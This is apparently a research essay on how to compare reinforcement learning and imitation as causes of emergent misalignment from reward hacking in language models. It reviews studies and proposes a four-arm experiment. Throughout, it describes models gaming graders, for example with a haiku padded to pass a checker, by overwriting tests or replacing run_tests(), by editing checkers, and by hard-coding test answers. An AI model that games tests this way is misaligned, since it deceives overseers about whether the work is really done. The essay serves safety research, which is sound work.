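Taylor and colleagues studied imitation alone in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant cheating at small tasks, many unrelated to programming. In one example, a user asks for a haiku about nature and says a grader will check its syllable structure and count its nature-related words. The assistant writes "tree" five times, then a line about sky, rivers and a mountain, then "leaf" five times. The syllable count is correct and every word relates to nature, but the result is a poor poem.

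Taylor and colleagues filtered the examples to exclude harmful behaviour. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 still became misaligned. The effect was much weaker in the smaller open models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes it as weak or absent in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

The haiku is very different from a program that overwrites its tests, which matters because the kind of task affects how misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one dataset and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on a new subject than to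 a new task on the same subject. The main results come from Qwen2.5-14B, and a Llama model and an OLMo model showed much the same pattern.

Askin and colleagues did not test reward hacking. If the same pattern holds for it, a model that copies coding exploits should misbehave most when it writes code and less in open conversation, which many misalignment tests use. Poems and other short pieces of writing, like those in Taylor and colleagues' mixture, are closer to conversation. A model that copied only coding exploits could therefore look better behaved in these tests than one that copied such a mixture, even though both learned by imitation.

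### Rewarding bad advice

Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared the two methods directly in *Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (2026). According to Puri and Prakash's summary, GRPO made open-weight models more misaligned than "sample-matched" SFT did. Rewards that could pass as harmless were enough to cause misalignment.

The experiment rewarded bad advice rather than exploits that break a test. The grader was a language model prompted to reward such advice, so the trained model only had to produce it and didn't need to find a flaw to exploit. The result is therefore more relevant to how reward and imitation spread bad behaviour in general than to what a model learns from beating a test.

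Even so, the researchers ran into a cold-start problem, which is another name for the exploration bottleneck. A chat model rarely gives bad advice, so a grader that rewards bad advice gives almost no reward at first. The researchers solved this with a short SFT warm-up.

The GRPO models had also done some copying during the warm-up. Puri and Prakash don't say how large the difference between the methods was, or whether the imitation models had the same warm-up. If both groups had it, the difference comes from the training that followed. Otherwise, the GRPO models' combination of copying and reinforcement learning could be responsible.

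The warm-up does not obviously explain the result, though. The imitation models learned entirely by copying, so they should have ended up more misaligned if copying were the more harmful method. The warm-up could still explain the gap if its examples were unusually harmful, or if reward strengthened something the models learned from them that further copying would have left unchanged.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides separate evidence that reward can cause misalignment. The researchers trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, using one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers caused significant misalignment in many subjects. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify,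 perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

Reinforcement learning made "helpful-only" starting models, which lack the usual safety training, substantially more misaligned than safety-trained ones. The researchers did not see this difference with SFT. They suspect that the starting model's behaviour matters more when the model learns from its own answers. A safety-trained model's inaccurate answers probably include fewer openly harmful ones, so there would be fewer for the reward to reinforce.

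Schreiber and Goldstein found roughly the reverse for SFT, with initially better-aligned models deteriorating more after fine-tuning on insecure code. They caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. If both patterns hold, the choice of starting model can bias the comparison, because a heavily safety-trained model would make imitation look worse and a helpful-only model would make reinforcement look worse.

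### What equal numbers of samples leave unequal

In SFT, a sample is one example answer. In GRPO, a sample could be a problem, any answer to that problem, or only an answer that earned reward. If a run uses 1,000 problems with 16 answers each, and 5,000 of the 16,000 answers earn reward, a matched SFT dataset could have 1,000, 16,000 or 5,000 examples, depending on which definition is used.

For the strictest match, researchers could save every rewarded answer from the GRPO run and fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on those answers. Both models would then learn from the same exploits in the same wording. This would remove the largest weakness in comparing a model that discovered its own hacks with one trained on a stronger model's hacks.

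The two methods would still give those answers different weights. SFT counts every example equally, while GRPO multiplies each answer's effect by its advantage. With pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick's expression for the advantage implies that the k passing answers in a group of G have a combined weight of √(k(G − k)). For a group of 16:

| Passing answers | Combined weight in GRPO | Combined weight in SFT |
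|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 |

GRPO learns most from an exploit while other answers in the group still fail, and it also makes those failing answers less likely. Once every answer in a group passes, it learns nothing from that group. The SFT dataset would consist mostly of answers from late in the run, when the model was hacking nearly all the time. These answers had little effect on the GRPO model, but SFT would give them full weight.

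Much of the harm may occur during such late training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints while fine-tuning on 5,400 code examples, 128 per step. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 but was not yet significantly misaligned. Misalignment rose sharply after that. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36.

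Step 8 corresponds to 1,024 examples. A researcher who matched a small reinforcement learning run with 1,000 of these examples would have concluded that imitation was harmless, while one who used all 5,400 would have concluded that it was harmful.

The learning rate matters as well as the number of examples. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the original rate, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. Reinforcement learning and SFT often use different learning rates, so training on the same number of samples doesn't ensure that both models change by the same amount. It would be more informative to measure misalignment at several checkpoints in each run and compare models that hack equally often.

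GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all pass, which might protect a model from this kind of overtraining. Nobody has tested this, and Jørgenvåg and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, since reward did more harm than imitation. However, their grader may have still provided a signal when every answer passed. If a grader gives scores on a scale, answers in a group rarely tie, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences.

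Reward and imitation also differ in who writes the text and how detailed the feedback is. Askin and colleagues varied these separately in a second set of experiments. They fine-tuned a teacher model to be misaligned and then used it to train students on harmless prompts, in three ways:

| Method | Who writes the answers | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | The words of the answers |
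| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | The teacher's probabilities for every possible next token |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote |

All the students started from the same aligned model. On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT, even though its students trained only on their own answers, as in reinforcement learning. Off-policy distillation, which trained students on the teacher's answers, passed on about as much as on-policy distillation. The more detailed feedback in distillation is therefore a better explanation for the difference from SFT than learning from one's own answers.

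That explanation can't account for Jørgenvåg and colleagues' result, because a reward gives less detail than an example. The training goals also differed, because a distilled student is trained to resemble a misaligned teacher in everything it writes, while a rewarded model only has to satisfy a grader.

Askin and colleagues also changed the prompts and answers while keeping the teacher the same. The data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher determined which tasks and subjects the misalignment affected most. In a comparison based on seeded demonstrations, the teacher is o4-mini or another stronger model, so its habits could influence the imitator even when the number of hacks is matched.

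### One frozen start for every run

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to let a model begin hacking, save a checkpoint, and start every later run from it. *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43* is a published checkpoint of this kind. Its developer trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps in the `run_tests()` environment, using teacher demonstrations for the warm-up. By then the model passed about 37% of the training problems and had a hack rate of about 9% (reported as 0.09), roughly a hundred times the 0.09% that Wong and colleagues measured in the untrained model.

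The developer wanted to study gradient routing, which directs the weight changes caused by hacks into a part of the model that can later be switched off. The planned runs compare versions of this method with a placebo, but the design would also suit a comparison of reward with imitation. The developer merged the warm-up's LoRA weights into the base model, and each run then trains a new set of added weights, which contain everything the run learns after the common start.

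A second model card, *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, shows how hard it is to choose when to freeze. Its default start is the checkpoint from step 10, when the student produced its first hack. The developer considers the 20-step checkpoint too far along because it hacked in about 84% of answers in a test meant to represent deployment, while the step-10 checkpoint hacked in almost none.

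The cards don't explain why the 20-step model's hack rate is 9% in training and 84% in that test. The step-10 checkpoint is also odd, because its training hack rate was 6.6% when its first hack appeared. The training figures may include the teacher's demonstrations, in which case they don't measure the model alone. Before using either checkpoint, a researcher should sample from it directly and count the hacks.

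Starting every run from the same model, one that has already learned the exploit, keeps chance discovery from affecting the comparison. In Wong and colleagues' runs on easier problems, four models in ten never learned to hack, while a model that copies examples has hacks to learn from in its first batch. Without a common start, a comparison might mix models that hacked throughout training with models that hacked only at the end or not at all. A common start also gives every run the same answer format, programming skill and knowledge of the exploit.

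Starting every run from the same frozen model does not remove the effects of the demonstrations. If the frozen model is already slightly misaligned, the models trained from it will probably be too, so a researcher needs to test it before training it further. Subtracting its score from theirs may not be enough, because a warm-up could amplify the effect of later training, as the synthetic documents did in *Shallow Beliefs*, and might do so more for one method than for the other.

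Repeating only the later runs can't show whether the warm-up biased the results, because each repetition starts from the same 20 steps. If those steps happened to favour a particular style of hack, ten more seeds would all inherit that bias and their agreement would be misleading. Several independent warm-ups would reveal the bias, and a few runs that found the hack without a warm-up would show whether the warm-up matters at all. Such runs are feasible with Qwen3-4B in this environment.

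### When imitation has almost no effect

A comparison also needs a model in which imitation causes measurable misalignment. If a small model's misalignment rate is 1% after imitating exploits and 1% after being rewarded for them, the two methods may be equally harmless, or there may be a floor problem, where neither method could have produced a measurable effect in that model.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and another on secure code. They then gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as consistently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure version with both of two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard. In three other models,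 the insecure version scored significantly worse with just one seed.

That count makes the size threshold look sharper than it is. Llama-3.1-70B worsened by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, an average of about 1.5. Qwen3-235B worsened by 1.02 and 1.21, an average of about 1.1. The Llama model had the larger average effect but missed the standard because its 0.99-point change was not statistically significant. However, the seven models with no effect all had 120 billion parameters or fewer, as did nearly every model in the reward-hacking experiments.

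In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained small models on three new datasets of harmful advice instead of insecure code. These models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work.

The training examples explain much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which the same model, Qwen3-32B, reacted very differently to code and medical advice:

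| Source | Model | Examples copied | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Medical advice | About 42% |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Medical advice | 0% to 9% |
| Puri and Prakash | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Harmful medical or financial advice | 1.2% to 8% |
| *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* | Small models | Harmful advice | 40% |

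Model size still matters within a dataset, as the two Qwen3 models show. But a small model that barely changes when trained to imitate code may change a lot when trained to imitate advice, so the minimum size for a strong effect depends on both the model and the examples. Reward hacks in code seem likely to have among the weakest effects, since they are less harmful than insecure code and just as far from ordinary conversation.

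A small model's weakness at programming may reduce the effect further. Askin and colleagues trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on an artificial language in which each task has two acceptable answers, one of them labelled misaligned. When they retrained the model to give the misaligned answer on one subject, the change spread more widely to other subjects for tasks the model had learned well. The comparison covers only six tasks and the answers have no meaning, so it is weak evidence at most, but it is consistent with copied exploits having little influence on a model that can barely write the programs in question.

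Low rates also take more answers to compare. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,300 answers from each model. For 20% and 40%, about 80 are enough. Sampling more answers from the same training run doesn't reduce the variation between runs, which was large in the Olmo experiments, so the 2,300 answers would have to come from several runs.

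The simplest safeguard is to fine-tune another copy of the same model on harmful advice and give it the same tests. If that copy becomes misaligned and the copies trained on exploits do not, the tests can detect misalignment and the model can develop it. The insecure-code runs on GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 served this purpose. It is also useful to have a clean version of each method, like the secure-code models here and the no-hack baseline in reinforcement learning, so that we can compare how much hacking increases misalignment under reward and under imitation.

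A more sensitive measurement can also help. Besides counting misaligned answers, Puri and Prakash calculated how often a model assigned a higher probability to harmful advice than to sound advice, after adjusting for length. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 24.8% of pairs before training and for 54% to 56% after SFT on 1,000 harmful answers, although the rate of misaligned written answers in its model family changed by only a few percentage points.

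The choice of measurement can change which method looks worse. Puri and Prakash also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two given answers. On the probability measure, DPO shifted Llama-3.1-8B further than SFT did, to between 67% and 71%, but shifted Qwen3-8B much less. DPO produced no misalignment in 800 written answers, while SFT produced some.

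## How each aid distorts the comparison with imitation

Most of the small models that learned to hack from reward had some help first, and the help can affect how misaligned they become. The table lists the main cases, with base hack rates from before reinforcement learning. A dash means the researchers reported no rate.

| Model | Environment | Base hack rate | Aid | Did it learn to hack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
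| 1.5B mathematics model | Mathematics with a fallible judge | About 0.01% | None | No |
| Qwen3-4B | `run_tests()` | 0.09% | Function named in the prompt | Yes, 79% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | djinn, 26 exploit types | – | Clues in the problems | Very slowly or not at all |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Countdown-Code | – | None | Yes, 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Countdown-Code | – | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and four others | Countdown-Code | – | None | No |
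| Qwen3-8B | Countdown-Code | 4.7% after seeding | Demonstrations, 1.2% hacks | Yes, over 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown-Code | – | Demonstrations, 1.2% hacks | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown-Code | – | Demonstrations, 5% to 20% hacks | Yes, about 80% |
| Olmo 7B and 32B | CodeContests, three exploits | 0% without the description | Description and prohibition | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | CodeContests, three exploits | 0% without the description | Description and prohibition | Yes, but 120B inconsistently |
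| Olmo 7B and 32B | CodeContests, three exploits | Extremely low | Documents | Yes, 4 runs of 4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | CodeContests, three exploits | Extremely low | Documents | No, 0 runs of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B | CodeContests, three exploits | – | None | Rarely hacked |
| The same two, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | CodeContests, three exploits | – | Documents or description | Yes |
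| Llama-3.3-70B | Coding problems with wrong tests | – | Description | Yes, near 100% in runs that learned |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Varied coding tasks with tools | 3% on a separate test | None described | Yes, 38% on that test |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Varied coding tasks with tools | – | Curriculum | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion) | Varied coding tasks with tools | – | Curriculum | Yes, but not in SWE-Fixer |

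Model size alone doesn't explain which models need help finding an exploit. On the same number puzzles, a 3B model found one unaided and an 8B model did not. Documents were enough help for a 7B Olmo but not for a 120B GPT-OSS.

Exploits that work on every problem seem easier to learn. Most of the successes involve an exploit of this kind, while djinn requires a different exploit for each flaw. GPT-OSS and Kimi handled many different flaws, but they had tools and could try again within an attempt. Exploits are also easier to learn when they are close to something in the prompt. Qwen3-4B's prompt included the name of the function it had to replace, and the Countdown-Code models had to write out the checker anyway, although six of the eight never cheated.

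Hard problems also make hacking more likely. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, the number of runs that learned to hack fell from ten out of ten to six. But djinn's problems were also hard, so difficulty alone isn't enough. The model's family matters in some settings. EleutherAI found that GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new problems much more readily than Qwen3 models. Yet a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, resisted the exploit in Countdown-Code but learned to hack on CodeContests. The experiments also differ in learning rate, run length and group size, so these patterns are only a rough guide to choosing an environment.

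### A hint that is missing from the test

A hint stays in the prompt throughout training, but researchers usually leave it out when they test the finished model for misalignment. The model may have learned to hack only when a prompt describes hacks. Khalifa and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by telling a seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to exploit the loophole during reinforcement learning. When they removed the instruction for the test, hacking almost disappeared. If misalignment depends on the prompt in the same way, a test without the hint won't detect it. A model that learned to imitate hacks without such a prompt isn't affected by this change, so the comparison would make reinforcement learning look safer than it is.

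A prohibition can bias the comparison the other way. In the main Olmo runs, each rewarded hack also broke an instruction, while a model that copies the same programs without the prohibition breaks none. Any misalignment caused by disobedience would then be attributed to reinforcement. The no-hack baseline doesn't remove this problem, because a model loses no reward by obeying the prohibition when the exploits are closed. The baseline and the hacking model therefore differ in how much they disobeyed during training as well as in how much they hacked.

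The remedy is to put the same system prompt in the imitator's training examples and to test every model both with and without it. A description that doesn't forbid the exploits would reduce the role of disobedience, but it may not be neutral. For example, the description in Hu and colleagues' runs still calls the exploits "reward hacks".

Real models also encounter such text, since they read about reward hacking in pretraining and users of coding tools sometimes tell them to leave the tests alone. This is a good reason to give a model the knowledge, but a weaker reason to use the hint, because an article from pretraining is not in the prompt every time the model earns a reward.

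### Copying before the first reward

A seeded model copies hacks from demonstrations before it earns any reward for hacking. Comparing it with an imitator is therefore a comparison between copying followed by reward and copying alone. The demonstrations can also determine the form of the hack. In Countdown-Code, the seeded model changed the checker in 99.96% of its hacks, while the unseeded model never changed it.

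Demonstrations also teach a model to solve tasks honestly, which may make it hack less. Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of about 60% from reward alone. When Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,000 answers, 5% of them hacks, the rate levelled off at about 19%. With 10% or 20% hacks, the model cheated roughly half the time. Perhaps the honest answers had made it better at the puzzles, so it had less to gain from cheating. Damani and colleagues got a hacking rate above 96% from the same model with 10% hacks, so training settings must matter as well.

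The seeding can still matter after reward has reshaped the behaviour, even though the copied hacks are few compared with those the model may produce during reinforcement learning. Five passes over about 187 hacks give a model 935 copied examples, while 160,000 answers during reinforcement learning would include 80,000 hacks if the model cheated on half of them. But most of the 80,000 would teach the model very little, because when every answer in a group is a hack, all the advantages are zero. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny argue that each run contains roughly one transition's worth of hacking updates, whenever the transition happens. The copied hacks come before that transition and can influence which hack it favours.

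Llama-3.2-3B would be a good model for testing how much seeding the demonstrations with hacks affects broad misalignment. It ended up hacking on about 80% of puzzles whether 5%, 10% or 20% of its demonstrations were hacks, and only the timing differed. If the three versions were also equally misaligned, the amount of copying would seem to matter little within that range. Khalifa and colleagues measured hacking but not broad misalignment.

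### Documents with a verdict in them

Synthetic documents can contain judgements as well as facts. Hu and colleagues generated theirs from seven statements about reward hacking. Six describe some form of it as misaligned, and the seventh is that developers are concerned about it. The instructions to the model that wrote the documents repeat the judgement. A model trained twice on 47,000 such documents that then learns to hack has learned to do something its training data repeatedly described as misaligned.

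The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* presented hacking as acceptable, but the models given them were still more misaligned after hacking than the models without them. The four hacking runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Both groups had final hack rates near 100%, so a difference in hacking can't explain the gap. The documents had raised scores on Monitor Disruption before the models received any reward, but the difference between the groups remained when Jose and Stastny left that evaluation out (p = 0.016).

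If researchers take a document-trained model that learned to hack from reward and compare it with an ordinary model fine-tuned on hacks, they will attribute the effect of the documents to reinforcement. In the Olmo and GPT-OSS experiments, documents alone significantly raised misalignment in two of the four models.

There is still a serious case for using documents, because pretraining data already includes articles about reward hacking, many of which connect it with misalignment. A model trained on such documents may therefore resemble a future model better than one that wasn't. But a future model would have been trained on those articles whether it then learned to hack by imitation or by reinforcement, so both models in the experiment should be trained on the documents. The documents also made up an unrealistically large share of their training stage, at half in the main *Shallow Beliefs*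 runs and all of it in the runs by Golechha and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

Giving both models the documents may not make the comparison fair. If the starting model matters more for reinforcement learning (RL) than for SFT, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests, the same documents could change the RL model's results more than the SFT model's.

### Help that adds little text

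A curriculum adds no text about the exploits and no copied answers, so the reinforced model doesn't learn the exploits by imitation. However, the model that comes out of the curriculum has already learned from reward to cheat in other environments, and so has any control that starts from it. To get a control that never learned to hack, the researchers would have to start it before the curriculum and close the exploits at every stage.

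A suggestive prompt, such as one that names `run_tests()`, is probably the least distorting kind of text, because it gives a clue without an example of hacking or an opinion about it. But these aids don't always work. Qwen3 models barely learned from the clues in djinn, and Kimi never found an exploit in SWE-Fixer. Researchers can choose harder problems in response, but a model without exploits then earns hardly any reward, which makes it a poor control.

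A model that finds a reward hack without the researcher's help may have learned it during its developer's training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies reward hacking in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and in Llama-3.2-3B because both models predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards in post-training. In a later model, habits learned from such training could interact with the experiment or hide its effect. For example, a released GPT-OSS model that finds an exploit unaided might be repeating one that OpenAI's training had already rewarded. Older models avoid this problem, but they tend to be weaker and may need more help from the researcher.

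### Four arms from one checkpoint

Since some help is often unavoidable, the simplest solution is to give it to every model in the comparison, as in the planned runs that start from *vgrout-bootstrap-leetcode-s43*. A comparison of reinforcement with imitation would need four arms:

| Arm | Training from the shared checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Open | Reinforcement learning with the exploit available |
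| Closed | The same reinforcement learning with the exploit removed |
| Hack-copying | SFT on hacks collected from the open arm |
| Honest-copying | SFT on honest answers, matched for problem and length |

The two effects are then

effect of reinforcement = open − closed

effect of imitation = hack-copying − honest-copying

where each arm stands for its misalignment score. To see why this helps, suppose that the scores add up from separate parts. The checkpoint has a score s, which includes anything the bootstrap contributed. Reinforcement learning adds r even when there is nothing to exploit, and learning to hack adds h. The open arm scores s + r + h and the closed arm scores s + r, so the difference is h. The same subtraction removes s and the general effects of SFT from the other pair.

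A closed arm trained with Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator would still reward a kind of cheating. The evaluator blocks all three of their exploits, but when their document-trained Qwen models passed it, most of the passes came from hard-coding answers to the test cases. Grading on tests that the model can't see would prevent this.

The closed arm also needs problems that the model can sometimes solve. Such problems make an exploit harder to discover, but that doesn't matter here because the shared checkpoint already hacks. The closed arm's correct answers can also serve as examples for the honest-copying arm. Problems as hard as those of Hu and colleagues would yield hardly any correct answers.

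The hack-copying arm should use hacks from throughout the open run, with their reasoning and the same prompts. Each imitation run should copy from a different open run. If all the imitators copied from one run, they would share its peculiarities, and their agreement would mean little.

Researchers should also test the shared checkpoint, because it already hacks some of the time and both controls may train the hacking out of it. A gap between the open and closed arms could therefore come from the open arm becoming more misaligned, the closed arm becoming less misaligned, or both.

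### A worked example with the wrong sign

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the original model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time, and training on documents raises this to 7%. The four arms start from the document-trained checkpoint. For comparison, a fifth model starts from the original and copies the same hacks.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Open | 12% |
| Closed | 9% |
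| Hack-copying | 12% |
| Honest-copying | 6% |
| Original model, copying hacks | 7% |

Across the four arms, reinforcement of hacking added 3 percentage points (12 − 9) and imitation added 6 (12 − 6), so imitation did twice as much harm. A naive comparison of the open arm (12%) with the original model that copied hacks (7%) makes reinforcement look worse by 5 points. This comparison is misleading because the documents added 5 points to only the open arm, and because reinforcement learning itself added 2 points while SFT itself removed 1.

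Comparing the open and hack-copying arms directly would also be misleading, because both score 12%. The shared checkpoint removes the difference in starting points, but only the controls show what each method does when there are no hacks.

The subtraction fails if the bootstrap changes how strongly a model responds to later training, as the documents did in *Shallow Beliefs*, so researchers should repeat the experiment with a different aid. Suppose they bootstrap with demonstrations instead, and the four arms score 7%, 6%, 9% and 3% in table order. The effect of imitation is still 6 points, but the effect of reinforcement has fallen from 3 points to 1. Reporting 3 points as the effect of reinforcement in general would then be wrong, because most of it depended on the documents. The conclusion that imitation was worse would hold under both aids.

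### Samples, hack rates or distance

The result also depends on how long each arm trains. Researchers could match the arms by number of samples, as Jørgenvåg and colleagues did, but one sample can change a model much more under one method than under the other. They could instead compare models that hack equally often, or models that have moved equally far from the shared checkpoint, usually measured by the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and the checkpoint's on a fixed set of prompts.

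Equal hack rates don't imply equal distances. If a checkpoint hacks in 9% of its answers and training raises this to 95%, the divergence must be at least

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.09) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.91) ≈ 2.1

A model stays at this minimum only if its hacks become more common while nothing else about its answers changes. SFT also teaches the wording of the examples, so it may move the model further for the same increase in hacking. Using hacks from the open arm should reduce the gap but may not close it.

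Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the open arm reaches a 95% hack rate at a divergence of 3 and the hack-copying arm reaches it at 6. If we match the arms by hack rate, the hack-copying model has changed more, which makes imitation look worse if misalignment comes from total change. If we match them at a divergence of 3, the open model nearly always hacks while the hack-copying model might hack half the time, which makes imitation look better if misalignment comes from hacking.

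Another drawback of hack rates is that they can't rise above 100%. In *Shallow Beliefs*, misalignment in the document-trained models stayed flat after hacking saturated, as one would expect if the updates had nearly stopped. SFT can keep changing the model after that point, and in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly mastered the skill. Two imitators with the same hack rate could therefore have very different misalignment scores. It would be fairer to compare the first checkpoint in each arm that reaches a chosen rate, such as 90%.

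Stopping training early won't always separate the skill from its side effects. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on medical data, early stopping avoided a broader tendency towards untruthfulness in 67% of cases. They found misalignment harder to separate from the task when the two are close in meaning.

Matching by hack rate doesn't work for the controls, because neither should hack, so distance is a better measure for them. The closed arm, for example, could train until it has moved as far as the open arm. This would probably take more steps, because the closed arm earns less reward. A sensible plan is to match the two hacking arms by hack rate and each control to its partner by distance, then repeat the analysis with all four arms at the same distance. If the ranking of the two methods changes, the experiment has not shown which is worse, and the researchers should report both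 results.

### How many runs

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how much misalignment varies between runs. The main error bars in *Shallow Beliefs* pool evaluation samples from all the runs in a condition, which Jose and Stastny acknowledge can understate this variation. They therefore also compared conditions using one score per run. With five runs in one condition and four in the other, the smallest p-value their test could give was 0.008, and the comparison between training with and without documents reached it. When conditions have equal numbers of runs, the same kind of test needs at least four runs per condition to get a p-value below 0.05. With three, the smallest possible value is 0.1.

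The ranges of scores in *Shallow Beliefs* imply a standard deviation between runs of roughly 0.07. If every arm varied that much, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level would require about this many runs per arm:

| Size of difference | To detect one effect | To detect a difference between the two effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 62 |

These are large-sample approximations, so the smallest figures are too low in practice. Comparing the effects of reinforcement and imitation takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting either effect alone, because the comparison combines the random variation of four arms instead of two. A difference of 0.10 is a realistic target because, without Monitor Disruption, document-trained models that learned to hack scored about 0.10 higher than those trained with the exploits closed.

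Small models may vary more between runs. Two seeds of the document-trained Olmo 7B averaged 19.3% and 15.0% over the four evaluations, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, although two runs give a very crude estimate. With that standard deviation, detecting the 3-point difference between effects in the worked example would take about 32 runs per arm, or 128 in total. Half of these would be reinforcement learning runs, which alone would use 768 processor-hours for each aid if each run took three hours on four H200 processors, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Most published comparisons have between one and five runs per condition.

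### Which arms researchers have already run

None of the main experiments has all four arms. A dash in the table means that the researchers did not report such a run.

| Experiment | Open | Closed | Hack-copying | Honest-copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo and GPT-OSS on CodeContests | Yes | Yes | Insecure code instead, Olmo 32B only | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 | Yes | – | Insecure code instead | – |
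| *Shallow Beliefs* | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Yes | – | Mixed with honest answers, as a warm-up | As a warm-up |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Yes | On different tasks | – | – |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | – | – | Insecure code instead | Secure code instead |

Several experiments include the reinforcement pair, and Schreiber and Goldstein have a version of the imitation pair for insecure code. Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared reward with imitation directly, but for bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* includes a reinforcement pair for wrong answers and also fine-tunes models on wrong answers.

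No experiment in the table fine-tunes a fresh model on hacks that a reinforcement run produced. Hu and colleagues came closest, but they only put the trained model's programs in other models' prompts and did no further training. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its own programs after reading ten from the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Some models can evidently copy hacks learned from reward easily, but this result doesn't show how training on those hacks would affect a model's behaviour elsewhere.

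The Olmo experiment would take the least work to complete. It already has open and closed arms, and its trained models, environments and documents are public. A researcher could sample hacks from the finished models and run both copying arms without any new reinforcement learning. But the document runs have only two seeds per model, so a reliable comparison would still require more reinforcement learning runs.
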